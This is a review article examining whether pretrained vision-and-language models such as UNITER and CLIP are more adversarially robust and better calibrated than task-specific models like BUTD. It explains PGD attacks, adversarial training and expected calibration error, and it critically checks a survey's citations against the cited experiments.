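# Adversarial robustness and calibration of pretrained vision-and-language models compared with task-specific models

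## Pretrained and task-specific models, and how robustness and calibration are measured

Vision-and-language models take an image and a text and return an answer, a label or a caption. Until about 2019, researchers mostly built a separate model for each task. Since then, they have usually trained one large model on many images paired with text, then adapted it to each task. *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (Nguyen et al., 2022), a survey of the field, calls the older approach direct fine-tuning and the newer one pretraining-finetuning. Accuracy rose with the change. Whether pretrained models are also harder to fool and more trustworthy in the confidence they attach to their answers, as many people believe, depends a good deal on which models one compares and what one measures.

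### One image and one question

Much of the early evidence comes from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a free-form question about an image. For example, if a photograph shows some people in a room with a stovetop and the question is "What room are they in?", the right answer is "kitchen".

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the task in this open form and built the first large dataset for it, with about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images. They asked crowd workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but any person could answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer scores min(*n*/3, 1), where *n* is how many of the ten gave the same answer. For example, "kitchen" scores 1 if at least three people wrote it and 1/3 if only one did. Published VQA accuracies are averages of these scores, so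 they are not quite the percentage of questions answered correctly.

### A task-specific model, step by step

Bottom-up top-down attention (BUTD) is a good example of a model designed for this kind of task. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model, which won that year's VQA challenge, and *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) gives its full specification. Readers can follow the kitchen photograph and its question, both from the first paper, through the model.

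An object detector first picks out regions of the photograph that probably contain something nameable, such as the stovetop or a person. It keeps up to 100 regions and turns each into a vector of 2,048 numbers. This is the "bottom-up" half, because the choice of regions does not depend on the question. A question encoder cuts the question to at most 14 words, replaces each word with a vector of 300 numbers, and feeds these vectors in order to a recurrent network. The network's final state, a vector *q* of 512 numbers, represents the whole question.

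The "top-down" half is attention, which weights the regions by their relevance to the question. For region *i* with feature vector *v<sub>i</sub>*:

$$a_i = w_a^{T} f_a([v_i, q]), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(a), \qquad \hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

The function *f<sub>a</sub>* is a small learned layer that takes the concatenated region and question as input, and *w<sub>a</sub>* is a learned vector that reduces its output to a single score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the kitchen example, the stovetop gets most of the attention weight, so the blended image vector *v̂* consists largely of stovetop features.

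Finally, a classifier passes the question vector and the blended image vector through one more layer each, multiplies the results element by element, and computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of 3,129 candidate answers. The candidates are the correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training data. The model returns the candidate with the highest score. It cannot return an answer that isn't on the list, and about 7% of the training questions have no correct answer on it.

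The scores need not sum to one. Training moves each candidate's score towards the partial mark that the candidate would earn, so Teney and colleagues describe the output stage as a regression that predicts whether each candidate is correct. This makes each score close to what a confidence should be. When they tried the more common design, in which the candidates' probabilities must sum to one, accuracy on the validation questions dropped from 63.2% to 60.5%.

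Large parts of BUTD, a "task-specific" model, draw on data from outside its task. The detector starts as a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, then trains on about 98,000 densely labelled images from Visual Genome to recognise 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes. The word vectors come from GloVe, which was derived from Wikipedia and news text. The classifier starts from GloVe vectors for the candidate answers and from ten photographs that Google Images returned for each answer. Accuracy fell by almost four points when Teney and colleagues replaced the detector's features with ordinary ImageNet features, and by just under one point when they learned the word vectors from scratch.

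A task-specific model is designed and trained for a single task, without large-scale pretraining on image-text pairs. Parts of it may well have been pretrained on images or text alone, so it differs from pretrained models only in degree, though some comparisons in the literature treat the difference as absolute.

### Three families of pretrained model

UNITER, developed at Microsoft (Chen, Li et al., 2019), takes its image regions from a detector trained on the same Visual Genome labels as BUTD's. Unlike BUTD, it processes regions and words together in a single transformer, which is pretrained before being fine-tuned for VQA. A transformer is a network in which every element can draw on every other element at each layer. During pretraining on about 9.6 million image-text pairs, the model learns to fill in hidden words given the image, reconstruct hidden regions given the text, judge whether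 an image and a sentence belong together, and align words with regions. The researchers then add a small classifier and fine-tune the model on VQA questions. Like BUTD, UNITER chooses from a fixed set of answers.

Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment that most comparisons lack. They held the architecture fixed and varied only the pretraining:

| Pretraining of the transformer | VQA | Image retrieval (Flickr30K) | NLVR2 |
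|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.03 | 61.74 | 51.02 |
| Text only (BERT weights) | 69.39 | 73.92 | 50.86 |
| 4.0 million pairs from web collections | 71.56 | 84.34 | 75.66 |
| 5.6 million pairs from COCO and Visual Genome | 72.47 | 83.72 | 76.91 |
| Both sets of pairs | 72.70 | 85.77 | 77.18 |

On VQA the whole gain from pretraining is 5.7 points, and 2.4 of those arrive with BERT, a language model that has had no images at all. NLVR2 asks whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. There text pretraining does nothing, and image-text pairs lift the model from coin-tossing to 77%. The gain from "pretraining" thus varies enormously with the task. The source of the pairs plays a part too: COCO supplies the photographs for VQA itself, and the smaller web set, though it has many more distinct images, helps VQA less. (Chen and colleagues removed the test images from the pretraining data.)

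The unpretrained transformer also does worse on VQA than MCAN, which scores 70.6 and is the best task-specific model in the comparison. The transformer architecture alone is therefore unlikely to explain UNITER's lead. But all of these figures are accuracies on ordinary test data, so they do not measure how the five models would behave under attack or how well calibrated their confidence is.

**Contrastive models.** OpenAI's CLIP learns to match images with texts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet, using very large batches of 32,768 pairs. One encoder turns images into vectors and another does the same for texts. For a batch of *N* pairs, the model computes all *N* × *N* image-text similarities, and training raises those of the *N*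 true pairs and lowers the others.

To classify an image, one encodes the names of the classes as texts and picks the nearest. For the kitchen photograph these might be "a kitchen", "a bathroom" and "an office". If *u* is the image's vector and *t<sub>k</sub>* the vector for class *k*, the probability of that class is

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(s \cdot \cos(u, t_k))}{\sum_j \exp(s \cdot \cos(u, t_j))}$$

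where cos is the cosine similarity and *s* a scale that the model learns during pretraining, with a cap of 100. A larger *s* makes every prediction more confident without changing which class wins. Used in this way, "zero-shot", CLIP needs no training examples for the task. Its confidence, however, rests on a scale fitted to a different job, that of matching captions within huge batches.

CLIP cannot answer open-ended questions on its own. Studies of its robustness and calibration mostly concern image classification and compare it with networks trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. These networks differ from CLIP in the amount and kind of training data, in the training objective and often in architecture.

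**Multimodal language models**, such as GPT and Gemini models, also take images, usually through a pretrained image encoder, and answer in text. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Visual Question Answering* that older models such as BUTD and UNITER choose an answer from a list, while a generative model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each conditional on the image, the question and the previous tokens. It could answer "kitchen", "a kitchen" or "They seem to be in a kitchen", so graders have to decide what counts as correct. Ma and colleagues also noted that research on robust VQA had hardly touched generative models, which is one reason so much of the older evidence concerns systems that few people would now deploy.

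### Two things that papers call robustness

According to Ma and colleagues, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "what sport is" in the first large VQA dataset. A model can do well on such questions without using the image, but its accuracy then falls on test questions with a different mix of sports. This difference between training and test data is called distribution shift, and it does not involve selecting questions to make that model fail.

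Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy on inputs that a person or an algorithm chose because they make it fail. Examples include a photograph of a kitchen with changes too small to notice that make the model answer "bathroom", and a question that a person kept rewriting until the model got it wrong.

Researchers on both subjects use the word "robustness" without qualification, and readers apply results from one to the other. Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, compared pretrained and task-specific models on reworded questions, logical reasoning, edited images and shifted answers. They state in a footnote on the first page, "We do not focus on adversarial robustness in this work", and explain that no adversarial benchmark was available to them.

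For image classification, Radford and colleagues follow earlier work in separating natural distribution shifts, which consist of new images from other sources, from synthetic ones, which people make by altering existing images. Adversarial attacks are synthetic shifts. The two groups are separated partly because several techniques that help on synthetic shifts often fail to help consistently on natural ones. Good results on natural shifts are therefore weak evidence about robustness to attacks. One of the seven natural shifts in their list is called ImageNet Adversarial, but it contains unaltered photographs, which its makers selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. It is therefore an adversarial test for that classifier but closer to a hard distribution shift for most other models.

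A model that is more accurate on ordinary data is usually more accurate on shifted data too. Radford and colleagues therefore distinguish effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, from relative robustness, which is any improvement in accuracy under shift. If a pretrained model beats a task-specific one by five points on both the original questions and reworded ones, it has shown relative robustness but perhaps not effective robustness.

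### Computed attacks

An attack on an image needs a limit, since an attacker without one could replace the image with a different one. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, usually caps the change to each pixel value. Image files store colour values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly under a stated attack and budget.

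The standard way to compute an attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

In this formula, *x* is the original image and *x<sup>t</sup>* is the altered image after *t* steps. *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer *y*, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>*L* gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves by the same small step α. *S* is the set of changes within the budget. The projection Π moves any value that has changed by more than ε back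 to the edge of the permitted range. After some tens of steps, the image looks much the same, but the loss may be very high. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that it needs full access to the model, in this case to compute the gradient. An attacker without access can try a transfer attack, computing the altered image on a different model and hoping that it also works on the target. A network's accuracy can differ considerably between the two. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper limit, because a better attack may exist. To look for signs of one, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000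 times around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses the parameters that minimize this worst-case loss on average over the data (the outer minimum). In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then trains on the perturbed images.

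In that work, networks needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Pretrained models tend to be bigger than the task-specific models they are compared with, so a difference in robust accuracy may come from size rather than pretraining.

Vision-and-language models make robustness harder to measure in two more ways. First, BUTD and UNITER both process images through a detector, so an attack that ruins the detector's output harms both models, regardless of later pretraining. Second, words are discrete, so the 8/255 limit on pixel changes has no equivalent for text. Researchers instead swap whole words or make small changes to the vectors that represent words and image regions inside the model. Li and colleagues change the vectors in their adversarial training method, with the stated aim of improving the model rather than producing real adversarial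 inputs. Improvement under these changes may not carry over to altered pixels.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with prediction *Ŷ*, truth *Y* and confidence *P̂*,

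$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

An accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated. In one set of experiments, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old five-layer one but much more overconfident. Simple methods can correct this. The main one is temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by one fitted number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change accuracy.

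No finite test set has enough answers at every exact level of confidence, so researchers sort answers into *M* bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

where |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*, *n* the total number, acc the accuracy within the bin and conf the mean confidence there.

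Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 45 of the first group right, so its accuracy there is 0.75, a gap of 0.15 from its confidence. It gets 26 of the second group right, so its accuracy there is 0.65, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

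The model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, but the single figure does not show this. Opposite errors can also give two models similar ECEs. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.443 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model, on VQA questions, and 0.431 for the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M on a test with COCO images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 55.6%, while SmolVLM2-500M was right more than 90% of the time at confidences around 0.5. A low ECE can also be misleading. If the model in the worked example had given every answer a confidence of 0.71, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

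The number of bins affects the ECE. If all 100 answers in the example go into one bin, the two errors partly cancel, and the ECE shrinks to 0.07, the gap between a mean confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.71. Very fine bins can inflate the ECE instead. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 0.8 confidence and gets 80 right has an ECE of zero with a single bin. With one bin per answer, the gap is 0.2 for each right answer and 0.8 for each wrong one, so the ECE is 0.32. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirms in simulations that binned ECE can overestimate the true error and that the best number of bins depends on the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper bounds on the bias and used them to find an optimal number of bins.

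Bins can also hold equal numbers of answers instead of covering equal ranges of confidence. In the simulations, this generally produced less bias. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of language models that take audio, uses such bins because equal ranges can leave some bins almost empty, which makes the accuracy measured in them mostly noise.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed ECE for two text-only language models with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins. With ten or more bins, LLaMA-3's ECE on languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%, and English remained better calibrated at every bin count. Large differences between models should therefore remain when the number of bins changes, but differences of about a point between papers that bin differently are unreliable. Some researchers also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and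 outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which needs no bins and is 0.22 in the worked example. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) relies on the Brier score where it disagrees with ECE. However, the Brier score is not a pure measure of calibration, since it also improves when confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

Measuring the calibration of a multimodal language model first requires choosing how to measure its confidence. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so longer answers tend to look less certain. Other papers ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or sample several answers and count how many agree. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a measure based on output probabilities had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 settings when models answered directly. When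 the models reasoned step by step first, agreement between samples had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16. A claim that one such model is better calibrated than another is therefore incomplete unless it names the confidence measure.

ECE can also end up measuring only accuracy. All 2,000 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's VQA answers in the *Edge Reliability Gap* data fell into the top confidence bin, and when a model is almost always certain, ECE is just its error rate. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same problem in models that stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. ECE and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.96 across models, so the study relied on plots of accuracy against confidence instead. In such cases, a pretrained model with a lower ECE than a task-specific one may only be more accurate, not better calibrated.

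## Where the claim comes from and what its sources tested

Nguyen and colleagues make the claim in three sentences, as part of a list of reasons for pretraining on images and text. They write that pretrained vision-and-language models are more robust to noise than task-specific ones, citing the VQA tests by Li and colleagues. They also write that pretraining raises the "adversarial robustness level of Vision-and-Language models" and that "Vision-and-Language pretraining polishes model calibration", citing *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) for both.

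Hendrycks and colleagues tested only networks that classify small photographs. None of these networks takes text as input, so none is a vision-and-language model. By "pre-training" they mean training on labelled photographs, mostly from ImageNet. The survey added the words "Vision-and-Language" to the claim.

The survey is inconsistent on this point. Elsewhere, Nguyen and colleagues describe a line of research they call "risk assessment", which exists because pretrained models are prone to problems such as adversarial examples. They list the paper by Li and colleagues there too.

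The survey does not seem to have a journal version, in which an editor or reviewer might have changed the wording. Its header names a journal issue of August 2018, four years before the survey appeared, but this is probably left over from the publisher's template. In July 2025, the bibliography site dblp listed one journal article by the survey's first author, Thong Nguyen, on a different subject (page *Thong Nguyen 0003*). The page also omits the survey's preprint, so it may be incomplete. Nguyen withdrew the preprint in December 2024, commenting that its content was outdated and that a completely new version should replace it, but did not mention the citations.

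### The argument about training from scratch

Hendrycks and colleagues were responding to a challenge to pretraining in general. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) had argued that pretraining only saves time. As Hendrycks and colleagues summarize the argument, a network that starts from random parameters catches up with a pretrained one if it trains long enough, even with only 10% of the COCO dataset.

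Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for ordinary accuracy and looked for benefits elsewhere. They tested resistance to attacks, training on wrong labels, training on classes of unequal size, detection of unfamiliar images, and calibration. Most of the tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The researchers shrank ImageNet's photographs to the same size for pretraining. In each test, the pretrained network and the one trained from scratch have the same architecture and size, unlike in most comparisons of vision-and-language models. The training schedules differ, however, which matters below.

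### The attack experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), using a 10-step attack. They compared it with a network that had adversarial training on ImageNet, followed by only five epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR. They tested both networks against a 20-step attack. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

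| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining, then adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain came only from pretraining with an untargeted adversary, which tries to cause any wrong answer. Hendrycks and colleagues write that pretraining with no adversary "does not provide substantial robustness", and that pretraining with an adversary that pushes each image towards one particular wrong class doesn't either. They give no figures for the versions that failed. Those figures would have been useful here because UNITER and CLIP were pretrained without an adversary.

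To test whether the pretrained network had simply seen more pictures of the things in CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from the pretraining data and repeated the experiment with a smaller network. Robust accuracy dropped by only 1.04 points. They also froze the pretrained network and adversarially trained only its last layer. This gave robust accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than full adversarial training from scratch. Adversarially pretrained features evidently carry over to new images.

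The gain shrank somewhat under stronger attacks but did not disappear. With 100 steps instead of 20, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.2%. With 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, an outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, reduced it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) then tested the published networks with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. They measured 54.92% on CIFAR-10 and 28.42% on CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, whose training method Hendrycks and colleagues had followed, scored 44.04% in the same test, about 11 points below the Hendrycks network. Many other defences did much worse, and eight of the 49 models tested scored more than 30 points below their published figures.

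Part of the 11.6-point gain may come from the shorter training schedule rather than from pretraining. The CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch overfitted badly, reaching 100% accuracy on its attacked training images but 45.8% on attacked test images. It trained for 100 epochs, while the pretrained network was fine-tuned for five and so had far less time to overfit. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how a network trained from scratch does if its training stops earlier.

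### The calibration experiment

Here ordinary pretraining, without any adversary, did help. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the root-mean-square calibration error,

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid C=c) - c\right)^2\right]}$$

where *C* is the network's confidence. It resembles the ECE but squares each gap before averaging, so large gaps count for more. They also reported the mean absolute error, which is the ECE with bins that adapt to the data. Besides the two CIFAR sets they used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes at 64 × 64 pixels, and removed those classes from the pretraining data.

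| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS error, from scratch | 6.4 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| RMS error, pretrained | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Mean absolute error, from scratch | 2.9 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Mean absolute error, pretrained | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Pretraining more than halved the RMS error on every dataset. This improvement did not depend on ImageNet, since pretraining on Places365, a collection of scenes, reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 3.1%.

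These effects are large, but the two sets of networks differed in more than pretraining. The scratch networks trained for 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The pretrained networks were fine-tuned for 10 epochs on CIFAR or 20 on Tiny ImageNet, with a learning rate a hundred times smaller and no dropout. A network that keeps training on images it already classifies correctly can grow more confident in them, so longer training alone could have made the scratch networks overconfident. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report fine-tuning for 100 epochs or stopping the scratch networks early, either of which would have separated the two explanations.

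The calibration errors are also reported without the networks' accuracies, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement merely reflects fewer mistakes. Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, lowered the pretrained network's RMS error on Tiny ImageNet further, from 4.15 to 3.55. There is no corresponding figure for a network trained from scratch, so temperature scaling alone might have achieved most of the improvement that pretraining did.

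The confound matters less in practice than it does for the explanation. Pretraining makes short fine-tuning possible, because a network with random parameters usually cannot learn a task well in 10 epochs, whereas a pretrained one can. In an experiment that illustrates this, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced between none and all of the training labels with random wrong ones and averaged the test error across that range. Pretraining cut the average from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. They also showed that a scratch network gets worse if it trains too long on wrong labels, because it starts to memorize them. The pretrained network stops training after 10 epochs, before it has had much chance to memorize them.

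The gains were even bigger when some classes had far fewer training images than others. On the most imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, test error was 23.7% with training from scratch, 19.7% with the best method designed for imbalanced data, and 8.0% with pretraining.

Pretraining improved the detection of unfamiliar images on average, but not for every kind of image. A network should give images from outside its training classes lower confidence than familiar ones, and its score is the probability that it does so for a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. Guessing scores 50%. Pretraining raised the average score from 91.5% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10, from 69.4% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 71.8% to 73.9% on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it lowered the score for four of the eight kinds of unfamiliar image, including photographs of scenes. The score for pure Gaussian noise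 rose from 49.4% to 67.4%, and without it the average would have fallen slightly. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 also comes from two kinds of random noise.

### Later work on attacked image classifiers

Ordinary pretraining may reduce adversarial robustness. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, all without adversarial training. On a dataset of pet photographs, pretraining raised clean accuracy from 60.6% to 89.8% but lowered accuracy under a 10-step attack from 40.2% to 15.7%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was about 95.5% with or without pretraining, but pretraining lowered accuracy under attack from 57.3% to 1.3%. Accuracy under attack fell on all seven datasets. The perturbation budget was tiny (0.5, apparently out of 255), which is why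 networks without adversarial training kept any accuracy under attack.

Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to the pretrained network. They computed a single pattern that fools this network on most images, then added the pattern to the new task's test images. The fine-tuned networks lost much of their accuracy, while the networks trained from scratch were barely affected. Fine-tuned networks seem to inherit features that help on clean images but are easy for an attacker to exploit.

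Their own stronger tests weaken the finding, though. Under an attack they label AA, presumably AutoAttack, the scratch network's accuracy on photographs of cars fell from 53.6% to 3.5% at the same budget, close to the pretrained network's 2.5%. On flowers the pretrained network did better, with 11.4% against 3.5%. Much of the scratch networks' apparent advantage on such datasets came from an attack too weak to find their errors. On CIFAR-10 the scratch network kept a real advantage, with 18.6% against 0.4%. A fair conclusion is that ordinary ImageNet pretraining gives no protection and sometimes removes what little there was.

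Neither kind of network is suitable for use against a serious attacker, so it is more useful to compare starting points for adversarial fine-tuning. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, found that starting from an adversarially pretrained network is especially important when fine-tuning updates only a few parameters. They also tested whether more pretraining data could replace adversarial pretraining. Starting from CLIP, an image-text model, gave no higher robustness than starting from an ordinary network pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet.

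Starting adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary pretrained network can also hurt performance. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) covers two transformer-based image networks, five datasets and perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Adversarial fine-tuning often left clean accuracy far below that of ordinary fine-tuning, and sometimes the network failed to learn the task at all. The severity depended more on the task than on the network.

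*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the largest of these studies, adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets and ranked them by accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur, and under three types of attack. Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places after five epochs of fine-tuning, and also when only the last layer was trainable. But after 50 epochs, a convolutional network with ordinary pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs came first, a network of the same design with CLIP-style pretraining came fourth, and the best adversarially pretrained network came ninth.

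Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs, so their finding that only adversarial pretraining helps may hold for short fine-tuning but not in general, although the networks, datasets and budgets differ too much to be sure. The 2025 ranking cannot show that ordinary pretraining adds robustness, because it contains no networks trained from scratch and every network in it was adversarially trained during fine-tuning. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) found that the robustness of fine-tuned classifiers varies with the dataset and the number of samples, and they advise choosing a pretrained model to suit the task.

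### Later work on their calibration

The calibration result has held up better, though more pretraining does not always improve calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* varied the size of the pretraining dataset and the number of pretraining steps, one at a time. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, dataset size had little consistent effect on calibration error. Longer pretraining increased the error slightly, even as it made the classifiers more accurate. All of these networks were pretrained, so the experiment doesn't show how they would compare with networks that had no pretraining.

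*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compares classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models with classifiers trained from scratch, with attention to images that differ from the training data. The pretrained classifiers were better calibrated, and a separate analysis of model size attributes the improvement to pretraining rather than to larger models. Correcting their confidence after training still improved their calibration significantly, so the correction is useful even for a pretrained classifier when its confidence needs to be trustworthy.

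### From photographs to images with text

The remaining paper, by Li and colleagues, does concern vision-and-language models. They set adversarial robustness aside in a footnote, so their paper is not evidence about attacks. In a paragraph on terminology, they add that adversarial machine learning researchers would call what they measure "generalization" on difficult benchmarks. The survey's phrase "robust to noise" also fits poorly, because Li and colleagues add noise only in training. Their tests measure distribution shift, and the pretrained models did beat task-specific ones on many of them, so the survey does have a relevant source on distribution shift.

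Neither cited paper supports the claim about adversarial robustness, because neither reports an attack on a vision-and-language model. The closest analogy, in Hendrycks and colleagues' results, points against the claim. They found no substantial gain in adversarial robustness from pretraining without adversarial examples, and image-text pretraining normally doesn't include them.

The claim is more likely to hold for calibration, because ordinary pretraining improved it in 2019 and again in 2025, but this is still a guess by analogy. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, while a model that answers questions can also misunderstand the question, or ignore the image and rely on the wording. Hendrycks and colleagues also compared pretraining with no pretraining, and task-specific vision-and-language models rarely lack pretraining entirely. BUTD's object detector starts from a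 network trained on ImageNet, so by the standard of the 2019 experiments BUTD is already a pretrained model. It may therefore already have any calibration benefit that ImageNet provides, and neither cited paper measures the benefit of adding image-text pairs.

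## Tests with reworded questions, edited images and shifted answers

A model that answers "yes" to "Is it safe to turn left?" should also answer "yes" to "Can one safely turn left?" Examples in *Cycle Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* show that some VQA models did not do so in 2019. That paper introduced VQA-Rephrasings, a benchmark for which people reworded 40,000 questions three times each. Li and colleagues compared UNITER with task-specific models on nine benchmarks, including VQA-Rephrasings.

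Of the other eight tests, three use more complicated questions to test logic and reasoning, one pairs hard questions with simpler ones about the same image, and two use edited photographs. The last two change how often each answer is correct. For VQA-CP v2, for example, researchers sorted the VQA v2 questions into 65 types by their opening words and gave each type different answer frequencies in training and testing. A model that has learned to answer "tennis" to questions about sport will do badly on this test.

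| Benchmark | What the test involves | Task-specific model | Its score | UNITER-base | UNITER-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings | Reworded questions | BAN with cycle consistency | 56.59 | 64.56 | 67.64 |
| VQA-LOL Compose | Yes/no questions joined by "and", "or", "not" | LOL | 48.99 | 54.54 | 58.60 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement | The same, with added questions about objects and captions | LOL | 50.54 | 50.00 | 55.95 |
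| VQA-Introspect | A reasoning question and a simpler one, both to be answered correctly | Pythia | 50.05 | 56.80 | 57.64 |
| GQA | Machine-generated questions with several steps | NSM | 63.17 | 59.99 | 60.30 |
| IV-VQA (lower is better) | An irrelevant object removed from the image | SAAA | 7.53 | 8.47 | 8.20 |
| CV-VQA (lower is better) | One of the objects to be counted removed | SAAA | 78.44 | 40.67 | 36.66 |
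| VQA-CP v2 | Shifted answer frequencies | MUTANT | 69.52 | 46.93 | 50.98 |
| GQA-OOD | Shifted answer frequencies | MMN | 52.70 | 53.43 | 53.65 |

UNITER-base does better in five of the nine comparisons and worse in four. UNITER-large, which has 24 layers instead of 12, does better in one more, so model size alone can decide the result of such a comparison.

### Seven rivals for one model

The task-specific scores come from seven different models, so the table does not show how any one of them would do on every test. Two of them also had advantages that UNITER lacked. MUTANT trained on many extra image-question pairs designed to counter the bias in VQA-CP, and NSM used scene graphs (annotations of the objects in an image and their relations), which only GQA provides. Li and colleagues point out both advantages. GQA also fits poorly in the list because its test questions resemble its training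 questions, and Ma and colleagues class it as an in-distribution dataset. Without GQA and VQA-CP, UNITER-base has five wins and two losses, and both losses are by less than one point.

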